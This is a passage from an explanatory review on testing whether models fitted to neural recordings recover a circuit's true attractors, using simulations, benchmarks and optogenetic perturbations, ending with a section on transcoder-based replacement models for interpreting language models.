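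The rival simulation has to resemble the recording about as well as the simulation with the attractor does. Otherwise the comparison is unfair, because the real data are already evidence against the rival. One way to get a close enough match is to fit the rival's equations to the real recording and use the fitted equations to simulate new data. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) does something similar with recurrent networks that include noise in their dynamics. The fitted networks generate long, stable trajectories whose variability matches that of the data, so a researcher could use them to simulate recordings.

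Suppose the analysis reports an attractor in 95 of 100 simulations that have one and in 60 of 100 simulations of a rival system that doesn't. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly such a report favors the attractor over the rival, is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A researcher who considered the two equally likely beforehand should give the attractor a probability of only 61% after such a report, despite the 95% recovery rate.

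| Attractor reported, true cases | Attractor reported, rival cases | Likelihood ratio if the analysis reports an attractor | Likelihood ratio if it reports none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| 70 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 35 | 0.31 |

The analysis in the last row misses 30% of real attractors, but its positive reports are by far the strongest evidence. In the first row, a report of no attractor would be more informative than a positive report, since it would lower the probability of a real attractor from 50% to 11%. Researchers can often move from the first row towards the last by adding a requirement, such as that the attractor also appears when they refit the data with a different class of model. They should then rerun both simulations, because the new requirement may exclude as many real attractors as false ones.

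Repeating the experiment in more animals may not strengthen the evidence. If the analysis finds an attractor in each of five animals, and its errors are independent, the likelihood ratio rises to 1.58⁵, or about 10. But the 60 rival cases may have arisen because the analysis always finds an attractor in 60% of rival circuits and never in the other 40%. If so, and all five animals have the same kind of circuit, the ratio stays near 1.6. The researcher can check whether the errors cluster this way by simulating several recordings from each rival circuit.

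The number of simulations also limits the conclusion. If the analysis reports no attractor in any of 20 rival simulations, its false-positive rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it also recovers the attractor in 95% of the simulations that have one, the likelihood ratio might be only about 7. With no false positives in 100 rival simulations, the upper limit falls to 3% and the ratio is at least about 32.

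### Networks trained on tasks as test systems

*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated recordings together with the networks that generated them, so researchers don't have to build every simulation from scratch. Earlier tests mostly used chaotic systems such as the Lorenz and Arneodo systems. Versteeg and colleagues consider these poor substitutes for a brain circuit because they receive no input and compute nothing, are more chaotic than networks that perform tasks, and have few dimensions, whereas the variety of human and animal behavior suggests that neural dynamics have many.

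In the 2026 version, which calls the benchmark a toolkit, Versteeg and colleagues soften this argument. They now treat chaos and dimensionality as separate from whether a system performs a task, and recommend trained networks as a complement to the chaotic systems. The point about inputs remains the strongest of the three, because a system without inputs can't be used to test whether a method mistakes input for internal dynamics. The point about dimensions also applies to the benchmark itself, since activity in its simplest task has about three dimensions. The 2025 preprint had three tasks, and the 2026 version adds the last two in the table.

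| Task | What the trained network does | What it tests in a fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-Bit Flip-Flop | Remembers the sign of the last pulse on each of three inputs | Recovery of attractors at the corners of a cube and unstable points along its edges |
| MultiTask | Performs any of 15 cognitive tasks on cue | Recovery of fixed points that change with the input |
| RandomTarget | Moves a simulated arm with six muscles to targets and corrects for bumps | Separation of internal dynamics from inputs that depend on the network's own output |
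| PhaseCodedMemory | Stores a stimulus in the timing of an oscillation | Recovery of rhythmic activity from sparse spikes |
| ChaoticDelayedMatching | Compares two cues separated by a delay | Recovery of nearly chaotic dynamics |

For most tasks, Versteeg and colleagues pick fewer than 100 of the network's units, scale their activity to get firing rates, and draw spikes from a Poisson distribution. For PhaseCodedMemory they simulate 600 neurons that fire about twice per second, like a recording from the hippocampus. The fitted model receives the spikes of some neurons and must predict the firing of the rest.

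### Scores with and without the true answer

The benchmark uses rate R² and state R², which require the true firing rates and latent variables. It also includes two scores that researchers can calculate for real recordings.

Co-smoothing measures how well the model predicts the spikes of neurons left out of its input. The score is the log-likelihood of those spikes under the model minus their log-likelihood under each neuron's average rate, with the difference divided by the number of spikes. The highest achievable score depends on the neurons recorded, so scores from different recordings are hard to compare. For example, if a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second half the time and 30 the other half, even a model that predicts its rate exactly has an expected score of only about 0.19 bits per spike.

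Cycle-consistency detects latent activity that has no effect on the predicted rates. The researcher fits a linear map from the model's latent variables to its predicted log rates, drops the directions that hardly affect the log rates, and inverts the map to reconstruct the latent variables. The score is the R² of this reconstruction. If a model has two latent variables of equal variance and one doesn't affect the rates, the model scores 0.5.

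Versteeg and colleagues fitted 35 neural ODEs to the Three-Bit Flip-Flop recordings, five at each of seven latent dimensions from 2 to 64, and gave them the true inputs. Models with two latent variables reconstructed the activity poorly, and the largest models had latent activity that the true system lacked. Across the 35 fits, co-smoothing had a strong linear relationship with rate R², as did cycle-consistency with state R². This helps researchers who don't know the true system, though Versteeg and colleagues warn that latent activity with a very small effect on the rates can go undetected.

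Neither score tests for fixed points. In an earlier example, a surplus variable gave the model six false fixed points, but cycle-consistency could not penalize it because the variable stayed at zero on every trial and so contributed no variance. The 2026 version adds a score that depends more directly on the dynamics, the Lyapunov spectrum, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories separate or converge. The models whose largest Lyapunov exponent best matched the true network's had 8 to 16 latent variables. At that size, reconstruction had stopped improving and invented activity was beginning to appear.

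### Accurate activity with the wrong fixed points

The most important result for judging claims about fixed points comes from fits that had to infer their own inputs. Versteeg and colleagues fitted several LFADS models to the Three-Bit Flip-Flop recordings and varied the penalty on inputs that differ from an assumed distribution that favored brief, rare pulses. They measured input R², the share of the variance in the true inputs that a linear function of the inferred inputs explains.

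Many models with high co-smoothing and cycle-consistency scores inferred the inputs very badly. Models could produce latent activity almost identical to the true network's whether or not their inputs were accurate, but only those with accurate inputs had the right fixed points. In one model with inaccurate inputs, the search found no fixed points at the corners of the cube and no unstable ones anywhere. The inferred inputs resembled the network's memory state, so the model was storing the memories in its inputs rather than in its dynamics.

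Raising the penalty improved input R² until the model began to underfit. The researchers could find the best setting only because they knew the true inputs, and they expect that setting to fail on recordings with different properties. They had also assumed the right number of input channels, and the distribution they favored suited the task, whose inputs were pulses. A researcher working with real data should therefore choose the penalty without using the simulated truth, then check whether the resulting fixed points are correct.

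In the RandomTarget task, even a linear model seemed to capture the general structure of the activity, because it was given the true inputs and could get much of that structure from them. The same class of model had failed on the much simpler Three-Bit Flip-Flop task. Including a model too simple to represent the true fixed points is an easy way to spot an uninformative test, because if that model also scores well, a good score is weak evidence that a model has recovered the dynamics.

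In PhaseCodedMemory, the trained network stored both stimuli on overlapping rings of activity and distinguished them by timing. In the fitted LFADS models, the stimuli appeared to be stored as different firing levels instead. As the models grew larger, rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 but state R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92, so choosing the model with the best reconstruction would have meant choosing one with less accurate latent activity. It is worth comparing the mechanism as well as the score, because even a model with a state R² of 0.92 had the wrong memory mechanism.

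Duran Urriago (2025), in *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, compares the fixed points and time constants of trained networks with those of models fitted to their activity, which the benchmark's main scores leave out. The task is to make a decision based on a series of random clicks. The thesis finds that a model can fit the activity well without preserving the time constants. It also finds that state R² and cycle-consistency are reliable for low-dimensional models, which is a reason for caution when a fitted model has many latent variables.

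This is an undergraduate thesis, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study, and its result is not a reliable estimate of how often time constants are wrong. But the result is plausible, since Qian and colleagues found much larger errors in time constants for models that fitted almost perfectly. Anyone who reports a time constant can repeat the comparison on a simulation of their own experiment.

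### Comparing two systems without matching their fixed points

It is hard to match fixed points one by one when systems have many latent variables. Dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, instead gives a single distance between two systems, calculated from their activity. It has three steps:

1. Stack delayed copies of each system's activity into long vectors, or transform the activity with a kernel, so that a linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics.
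2. For each system, fit a matrix that predicts the next vector from the present one. Call the matrices A and B.
3. Find the rotation or reflection C that makes A and CBC⁻¹ as similar as possible. The remaining difference is the distance.

Rotating or reflecting B doesn't change its eigenvalues, so two systems can have a distance of zero only if their matrices have the same eigenvalues. But systems a small distance apart can still have very different time constants. For a matrix with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.5 and orthogonal eigenvectors, changing 0.99 to 0.95 gives a distance of 0.04, while changing 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.1. With 10 ms bins, the first change shortens a time constant from 995 to 195 ms, and the second lengthens one from 14 to 20 ms. DSA therefore gives a smaller distance for the change that would matter more to a claim about memory.

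Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested DSA on samples from Lorenz attractors and compared it with Procrustes alignment and centered kernel alignment (CKA), two measures based only on the shape of the activity. They added two different samples of noise to the same attractor, measured the distance between the results, and repeated this with the noise halved at each step. Since the attractor was the same, a good measure should hardly change. Across 1,400 comparisons, the distance changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA.

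In a second test, Guilhot and colleagues mixed two attractors and gradually reduced the second one's contribution. The distance should then fall in a straight line, and a linear fit had an R² of 0.99 for DSA, 0.97 for Procrustes and 0.96 for CKA. They call DSA's advantage on these tests very slight. DSA's distances also stayed furthest from zero, even though the systems shared an attractor, so a nonzero DSA distance is not by itself evidence that two systems differ.

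DSA's advantage was clearer in recurrent networks. Guilhot and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of subtasks and then on a task that combined them, in most cases allowing only the input weights to change in the second stage. Networks trained on more of the subtasks should have dynamics closer to those of a network trained freely on the combined task. Of the three measures, only DSA showed the expected order. This suggests that DSA can detect shared dynamics, but none of these experiments tested whether it can detect a missing fixed point.

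A recovery test is most useful when it compares the fitted model's distance from the system that generated the data with its distance from the rival. If the two distances are about equal, the analysis has not distinguished the hypotheses. The delays also have to fit within a trial. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays, six time steps apart, which span about 190 steps. With 10 ms bins, that would be about 1.9 seconds, longer than the 1.2-second delay period in the mouse experiment of Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues.

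DSA can't replace the comparison of fixed points, because its matrices describe only the activity it receives. An attractor that the activity never approached can't affect the distance. The LFADS models with accurate and inaccurate inputs had almost identical activity, so the DSA distance between them would probably have been small, although only one of them contained the memories.

### Simulations in which recovery succeeded

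Several methods have found the right fixed points in simulations. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* reproduces a 2018 test in which Nassar and colleagues simulated a network of spiking neurons that chose between two options. They fitted spikes from only some of the neurons with a switching linear model whose rules form a tree, with each branch dividing the latent space more finely. The most detailed version had one saddle and two attractors, and its flow resembled a two-variable description that theorists had derived from the network's equations.

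This simulation is a more demanding test than those in the benchmark because its spikes took part in the dynamics, while the benchmark generates spikes afterwards from a network with continuous rates. But activity in Nassar and colleagues' network ended at one of the two attractors, so the data covered the regions that mattered most. Simulating a circuit that has no saddle, and in which an input determines the choice, would show whether the fitted model produces a saddle anyway.

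Poisson neural ODEs, which combine a neural ODE with Poisson spike counts, did well in the comparison with GRUs described earlier. This result supports claims only about fixed points near the data, and only at the high firing rates used in that simulation.

*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* uses FINDR ("flow field inference from neural data using deep recurrent networks") to test attractor hypotheses about decisions without choosing one in advance. In FINDR, a gated feedforward network determines the flow in a few latent dimensions. Each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the latent variables, passed through a smooth function that keeps it positive. Gaussian noise in the latent dynamics can account for some of the subject's wrong decisions, which a deterministic model would have to explain through differences in the starting state or the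 input.

If the noise has a constant size and every latent direction affects some neuron, FINDR comes close to meeting the conditions of the uniqueness theorem by Tolle and colleagues. A simulation with two latent variables, Gaussian noise and the same kind of readout would satisfy all of FINDR's assumptions, so recovering its fixed points would be the easiest possible test. A harder test would record a small fraction of the neurons in a long feedforward chain and check whether FINDR finds a line attractor. Other methods also need harder tests, because a simulation that shares the fitted model's equations can't reveal errors in them.

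The simulation should also include the difficulties of the real experiment. Thurm, for example, studied how activity in the prefrontal cortex of rodents changes while they learn a rule, using a recurrent network whose parameters can change over time. Before applying the method to the recordings, Thurm tested it on standard dynamical systems and on networks trained on tasks, and it reconstructed their dynamics. A recovery test for such a method should include fixed points that appear or disappear during the session, and a comparison case in which only the input changes.

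### Circuits that nobody simulated

The likelihood ratio compares only the systems the researcher simulated, and the real circuit may be unlike any of them. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 40% to an attractor, 40% to the simulated rival and 20% to some other mechanism. The analysis reports an attractor 95% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when the rival is the true mechanism. If it never reports one under the other mechanisms, a positive result raises the probability of an attractor to 90%. If it always does, the probability rises to 61%. More simulations of the first two systems cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

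Adding simulations helps only if they differ in ways that could change the result. A hundred more networks with new random weights may all share the same noise, low dimensionality and simple inputs. It's more useful to vary features that the recording doesn't determine, such as the number of unrecorded neurons, how long the input stays correlated, whether noise depends on the state, and how strongly non-normal the connections are. The researcher can then report when the analysis fails. If it fails only when inputs stay correlated for more than 500 ms, for example, the researcher could record from the areas that send those inputs to see whether the failure is likely to apply to the real circuit.

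## Perturbing the real system to test a predicted fixed point

An experimenter who can stimulate or silence neurons can test the recorded circuit rather than a simulation of it, by pushing the circuit into a new state and checking whether its activity then goes where the fitted model predicts. The usual tool is optogenetics, in which neurons carry a light-sensitive protein so that light excites or inhibits them.

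If the experimenter pushes on randomly chosen trials, the average difference between pushed and unpushed trials shows how the push develops, because the input cancels. Residual dynamics rely on the same cancellation, but they use natural deviations, which, unlike random pushes, can be correlated with the input. In an earlier example, deviations in the recorded area halved in every bin, but regression gave an eigenvalue of 0.93 because the input varied slowly. If we push that area by 1, the average difference is 0.5 after one bin and 0.25 after two, however slow the input is, so we recover the correct eigenvalue, 0.5. This works only if the input doesn't respond to the push.

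A push can also reveal false connections in a fitted model. In the two-neuron chain with a weight of 10, the model fitted to the second neuron had a time constant of 51, but if we push only that neuron, its activity decays with a time constant of 1.

### What different circuits do after a push

Suppose a fitted model has a line attractor. The table compares what the circuit should do if the model is right with what it should do under four other mechanisms.

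| Circuit | Push along the supposed line | Push off the line |
|---|---|---|
| Line attractor | Activity stays at the new place | Activity returns to the line |
| One point attractor | Activity returns to the point | Activity returns to the point |
| Two point attractors | Activity returns, or switches if the push crosses the boundary | Activity usually returns to the same point |
| Feedforward chain | Activity lasts until the signal reaches the end of the chain | Duration depends on which part of the chain the push reaches |
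| Stable circuit driven by input | Activity returns to the course set by the input | Activity returns to the course set by the input |

A push off the line is therefore a poor test on its own, because activity returns in most of these circuits. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* supports its claim of a line attractor partly with a brief optogenetic push. The study recorded 1,078 neurons in two mice and measured how long neurons in the medial habenula took to return to baseline. Activity should return quickly after a push off a line attractor, but it should also do so in a circuit with a single resting state, so only a push along the line can distinguish the two.

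Activity pushed off a true line attractor may return to a different point on the line. In the theory of Pagan and colleagues, a push at right angles to the line can shift the state along it by an amount that depends on the selection vector. Such a shift is therefore not evidence against a line attractor if the fitted model predicts a shift of that size.

The experimenter needs pushes of several sizes to distinguish a line attractor from two point attractors. In the circuit dx/dt = x − x³, activity pushed from 1 to 0.3 returns to 1, while activity pushed from 1 to −0.2 moves to −1. On a line attractor, activity would stay where the push left it. The experimenter has to look at single trials, because if noise sends half the trials to each point attractor, their average lies near zero and looks like a stable state halfway along a line.

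Ruling out a feedforward chain takes a longer recording. Suppose a push excites all 50 patterns of a chain equally. Of the summed activity, 50% remains after 25 time units, about 6% after 50 and almost none after 75. In a leaky line attractor with a time constant of 50, the figures are 61%, 37% and 22%. The two are hard to tell apart early, so the recording must continue for longer than activity could last in the longest plausible chain. Pushing different neurons also helps, because a push to the first pattern of the chain lasts about 50 units and a push to the last pattern about one. In a line attractor, every push decays at the same slow rate once the part of it that lies off the line has died away.

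### From a latent direction to a set of neurons

The fitted model gives a direction in latent space, but the experimenter has to stimulate neurons. The obvious choice is the neurons with the largest readout weights for that direction. These weights describe how the latent variable appears in each neuron's activity, which can differ from how each neuron affects the latent variable. Take two neurons that follow

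dx/dt = −0.1x
dy/dt = −10y + 29.7x

The activity of the two neurons, x and y, soon settles onto the line y = 3x, along which both decay with a time constant of 10. A model with one latent variable then fits the activity perfectly and gives y three times the weight of x. If we stimulate only y, the effect decays with a time constant of 0.1, because x drives y but y does not drive x. If we raise x by 1, y rises by 3 and both decay slowly, with a time constant of 10. An experimenter who stimulated only y would wrongly conclude that the circuit has no slow direction.

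Light that can only excite neurons adds another restriction, because moving activity along a direction in latent space usually requires some neurons to fire less. *A Framework for Closed-Loop All-Optical Control of Cortex-Wide Neural Dynamics*, a conference abstract, describes using a fitted model to compute which patterns of activity stimulation can reach. The method is meant to steer activity along any trajectory within that set, and the abstract predicts that other trajectories are hard to produce. The experimental results are preliminary and cover control of single brain areas. Designing a push with the model under test is also somewhat circular, because if the push fails, either the fixed point or the design could be wrong. Experimenters can reduce this problem by first stimulating small groups of neurons one at a time and measuring the effect of each.

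### The line attractor for aggression

Nair and colleagues inferred their line attractor from neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, where stimulation can trigger attacks, recorded while male mice met intruders. They fitted a switching linear model to the data from each of six mice, with seven or eight latent variables and three or four linear rules. Under the rule that applied when attacks were most likely, one direction in the latent space had a time constant of over 100 seconds, far longer than the rest. Activity along it rose as a mouse went from sniffing to mounting to attacking, and about 20% of the neurons contributed to it. The same analysis revealed no line attractor in the medial preoptic area, a hypothalamic region involved in mating, so the method doesn't produce one from every recording.

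Some sessions also included a natural perturbation, in which the experimenters removed the first intruder and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds later. Activity jumped away from the line, then returned to nearly the same place. This fits a line attractor, but a lasting input related to the mouse's surroundings could also have set that place. Across 14 mice, those that spent more time attacking had longer time constants (r² = 0.77). An input could also explain this, because a mouse that fights for longer receives longer-lasting signals from the fight. Nair and colleagues acknowledged that a definitive test would require perturbing the neurons themselves.

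A team that again included Nair reports such a test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. The technique required holding the mice's heads still, which kept them from fighting, so the researchers had them watch other mice fight instead. This substitution seems reasonable, because in freely moving mice about 70% of the neurons contributing to the line were the same during watching and fighting. In nine head-fixed mice, a model with two latent variables again had one slow direction and one fast one.

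The researchers then removed the other mice, left the animal in darkness and used a laser to stimulate chosen cells one by one or in groups. In the main experiment, they stimulated five light-responsive neurons with large weights on the slow direction, using two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. In eight mice, activity along the slow direction rose with each pulse and decayed so slowly that it had not returned to its starting level by the next pulse. In seven mice, stimulating five neurons with large weights on the fast direction pushed the state off the line, and it then returned to near its starting point.

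The researchers also moved the state along the line and then stimulated fast neurons. The state returned to its new place on the line instead of to baseline, which a circuit with a single attractor at baseline would not do. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons with little weight on either direction did not move the state along either one. Given the same pulses as input, the fitted model added them up much as the circuit did.

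An ongoing signal from the fight can't explain these results, since the fight was over. But the group experiments alone can't rule out two unconnected sets of neurons, one with slow internal chemistry and one without. Each set would respond to its own stimulation, and the slow set would stay active whatever happened to the fast one. To test for interactions, the researchers stimulated single slow neurons and watched the rest. Other slow neurons responded too, even when the analysis excluded every cell within 50 µm of the target, where stray light might have reached. In about 36% of pairs of slow neurons, one influenced the other more strongly than any slow neuron influenced a fast one.

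The strength of this coupling correlated closely with the time constant estimated from the same mouse's activity while it watched the fight (r² = 0.87 across eight mice). This is good evidence because the two numbers come from different experiments, but the sample is small and the correlation after the first pulse was weaker (r² = 0.59). Coupling strength had no relation to how fast activity rose during the fight (r² = 0.01). The researchers suggest that outside inputs drive the rise and the circuit's own connections determine how long the activity lasts.

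A short feedforward chain remains possible. To reproduce network time constants of about 50 to 200 seconds, the simulated spiking networks needed connections whose effects lasted about 20 seconds. Networks with ordinary fast connections failed at the measured coupling density. If each connection's effect lasts 20 seconds, four connections in a row could hold a memory for roughly 80 seconds, so the memory's duration no longer makes a chain implausible. The single-cell experiments could help test for a chain, in which a neuron that excites another should seldom receive excitation back from it.

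Activity also stopped building up after the third pulse. The researchers take this to mean the line occupies only a limited part of the state space. A leak faster than the fitted one would have a similar effect. If pulses come 20 seconds apart and each adds one unit, a time constant of 100 seconds gives levels of 0.82, 1.49, 2.04 and 2.49 just before the following pulses, and these levels are still rising clearly. A time constant of 20 seconds gives 0.37, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.57. Measuring how slowly activity decays from different levels after the last pulse would show which explanation is right.

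*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) extends the test to freely behaving female mice. The researchers briefly inhibited the same hypothalamic region with light while imaging a subset of its neurons. Activity left the line during the inhibition, then returned to the nearest fixed point of the fitted model, from several places along the line. The model predicted this recovery even though it was fitted without data from the inhibition or the 20 seconds after it, which is a stricter test than fitting the recovery afterwards. But inhibiting a whole network does not push activity in a chosen direction, and strong inhibition might be expected to erase the position on the line as well. If the state returned to its old position even after nearly all firing had stopped, something other than the firing must have stored that position, such as a slow chemical signal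 or activity in another region.

Some evidence supports a chemical signal. The researchers who ran the targeted-stimulation study also report that the line attractor dynamics and aggression depend on receptors for the neuropeptides oxytocin and vasopressin, which act much more slowly than ordinary transmitters. In that case, the level of the neuropeptide signal is part of the circuit's state, but models of firing alone leave it out. The fitted line attractor could still predict how activity responds to a perturbation, but the model's equations would describe neurons and chemistry together.

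Targeted stimulation did not obviously change the head-fixed mice's behavior. We can therefore be more confident that the hypothalamic circuit has an approximate line attractor than that the position of neural activity along it determines how aggressive a mouse is.

### Point attractors in mouse frontal cortex

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted networks to activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex, where mice plan which way to lick, and the fitted networks had one attractor for each choice. Nair and colleagues cite earlier experiments in this area as a model for the test they propose, because activity there quickly returned to a point attractor after optogenetic stimulation ended.

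The memory doesn't necessarily lie in the perturbed neurons just because their activity recovers. When researchers silenced the premotor cortex in one hemisphere of mice that were planning a movement, the activity specific to that movement recovered quickly, but it did not recover when they silenced the premotor cortex in both hemispheres. The intact hemisphere can therefore act as an unmeasured input that restores the plan in the other, and a model fitted to one hemisphere might wrongly represent this recovery as the effect of a local attractor.

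If a distant area had stored the plan and sent it to premotor cortex as a steady input, the plan should have returned once the silencing of both sides stopped. It did not, so premotor cortex must take part in storing it. The thalamus may also take part, since its activity depends on the cortex. Two attractors would explain the loss, because silencing moves the state near the boundary between them and noise then decides the outcome. A line attractor would also explain it if silencing erased the position along the line. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether activity on single trials ended up at two levels or at many.

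The experimenter also has to choose which aspect of the activity to compare. *Relating circuit dynamics to computation*, the abstract of a talk on motor preparation, reports that certain dimensions of population activity were remarkably robust to optogenetic perturbation. A distance calculated over all neurons could miss a recovery along those dimensions if the activity stayed displaced along others.

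### Slow directions in monkey motor cortex

In motor cortex, perturbation exposed a wrong prediction by a model that fitted ordinary activity well. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, compared three accounts of how the area produces reaches:

- In a reservoir, the circuit can sustain activity in a great many directions, so almost any push should have long and complex effects.
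- In a low-dimensional circuit, only a few directions sustain activity, and only pushes that reach those directions should last.
- In a path-following circuit, inputs from elsewhere set the course, and every push should die out quickly.

O'Shea and colleagues excited neurons at four sites with 200 ms of light while two monkeys performed a reaching task, recording more than 200 neurons at each site. The light moved the activity farther than the greatest distance between any two states in normal reaching. But the displacement vanished soon after the light went off and the monkeys' reaches did not change, which is strong evidence against the reservoir hypothesis.

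A linear model fitted to the trials without stimulation predicted a slow decay instead. The push had a large component along directions in which activity normally varies a lot and changes slowly, and in the model those directions sustain activity. This is the same mistake as expecting a push to y to last in the two-neuron example. When O'Shea and colleagues added the stimulation trials to the fit, the linear model could reproduce the fast decay, but it failed again when they shuffled the strength of the push among the neurons.

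They then built networks of 1,500 to 2,500 units, with separate excitatory and inhibitory units that balanced each other. The networks confined slow dynamics to a subspace with one dimension for every 100 units, and activity within this subspace evolved according only to its position there. These networks, also fitted only to ordinary trials, explained ordinary activity about as well as the linear model did, but they predicted the rapid recovery. In the network, extra excitation first raises the activity of excitatory and inhibitory units together, and the balance between them then cancels most of the increase. A push in a random direction has only about √(1/100), or a tenth, of its length inside the slow subspace, so little remains to affect the reach.

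The rapid recovery was also consistent with path-following, so O'Shea and colleagues turned to electrical stimulation in two other monkeys. Over 21 sessions, the pulses often drew the activity for different reaches together, and the effect lasted for hundreds of milliseconds. A network fitted to ordinary trials predicted much of the activity over the next 200 ms, and predicted it better than versions with scrambled dynamics. In primary motor cortex, the hand's velocity changed more when the states converged more (R² = 0.63), but the overall size of the neural displacement did not predict the change.

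This is good evidence that the fitted dynamics apply to states away from normal trajectories, and that a trajectory set entirely by external input is not enough to explain the activity. It is less clear whether the dynamics belong to motor cortex alone. O'Shea and colleagues suggest that the electrical pulses may have recruited fibers from the thalamus, and they interpret their model as describing cortex and thalamus working together.

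Inputs can also speed up recovery. In *Continuous sensorimotor transformation enhances robustness of neural dynamics to perturbation*, Zheng, Wang and Cui (2025) electrically stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys preparing to reach for a still or moving target. Stimulation delayed reaches to still targets but not to moving ones, and neural activity recovered faster when the target moved. In their network model, continuous feedback about the target corrected the error. A researcher who tested only moving targets could mistake this correction for a strong local attractor. Repeating the perturbation under a different input, as this study did, is a good way to find out how much of the recovery comes from the input.

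### How hard to push

Strong stimulation can drive neurons to rates they never reach naturally, where a model fitted to natural activity doesn't make reliable predictions. If the state then fails to return, the stimulation may have pushed it into another basin, so the failure doesn't refute the attractor. The hypothalamus experiment largely avoids this problem because the stimulated neurons reached activity levels similar to those during the observed fight. Light stimulation in monkey motor cortex drove activity outside the normal range, which makes the successful prediction more impressive but provides less evidence about the Jacobian near any one fixed point.

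Weak pushes keep the system where the linear approximation holds, but their effects are hard to detect. Suppose we want to know whether a push in some direction decays with a time constant of one second or ten. After one second, 37% of the push remains if the time constant is one second, and 90% if it is ten. If the push is half as large as the standard deviation between trials, these outcomes differ by about 0.27 standard deviations. To make that difference three times its standard error, we need about 250 pushed trials and 250 unpushed ones. A push of two standard deviations needs only about 16 of each, but is more likely to leave the region where the approximation holds, so it makes sense to use several strengths. If the remaining fraction is the same for all of them, the linear approximation is probably adequate. If it changes with strength, the fitted model should predict how.

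Shining light on a whole area pushes activity in many directions at once, including along parts of a chain that the experimenter doesn't record. The slowest part of the response dominates once the rest has decayed, so the measured time constant may belong to neurons outside the recording. Stimulating single cells or small groups avoids much of this problem but produces smaller effects. A null result from stimulating five neurons in a large network is weak evidence that the slow direction doesn't exist, unless the same stimulation measurably affects the neurons it was supposed to move.

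## The same question for replacement models of neural networks

An artificial neural network is far easier to perturb than a brain. Researchers can read the value of every unit, set any unit to any value, and see the whole input. But these values alone don't explain how a large network works, because there are too many of them and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain networks in human terms, often train a more readable model to imitate part of a network and study this replacement model instead. Its steps may differ from the network's, just as a fitted model's fixed points may differ from the circuit's.

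Much of this work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time.

### Building the imitation

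A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP. Researchers train it to predict the MLP's output from its input while keeping only a few of its hidden units, called features, active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

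a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the activity of that layer's features, E and D hold weights, and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the MLP's output y_ℓ. JumpReLU returns its input if that is above a threshold and zero otherwise. Training minimizes

Σ_ℓ |ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ|² + λ Σ_i tanh(c |d_i| a_i),

where the second sum runs over all features, d_i lists all the output weights of feature i, and the researcher chooses λ and c. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs about λ however active it is, so the second term roughly counts active features. Neither term depends on how the original MLP gets from its input to its output.

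Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

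When they replaced all the research model's MLPs with the imitation at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on its own prompts for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. These figures depend too much on the prompts to be compared between studies.

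### An exact match by construction

Because errors in early layers distort the later ones, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" for each prompt they study. They keep the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalize the residual stream at their original values, then add to each imitated MLP output its exact difference from the original output. The local model therefore reproduces every output of the original on that prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the same correction. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture.

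This exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because random features would also match, with the error terms accounting for almost all of the match. Error terms can hide a wrong mechanism, much as inferred inputs did in the Three-Bit Flip-Flop benchmark.

Researchers draw the local model as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Each connection measures how much one node contributes to another on that prompt. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so researchers cannot trace the computation back past them.

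Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of the influence from the prompt to the predicted token that passes only through non-error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from non-error nodes, which gives partial credit to paths that include some errors. For the best transcoder in that paper, the averages over 100 prompts were 0.62 for replacement and 0.90 for completeness. The scores can differ this much because errors accumulate along a path. If features supply 90% of the input at each of five successive steps, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the influence avoids every error term. A reader who sees only the completeness score could think that the graph explains nine tenths of the computation, when about 40% of the influence passes through at least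 one error term.

### Perturbing the original network

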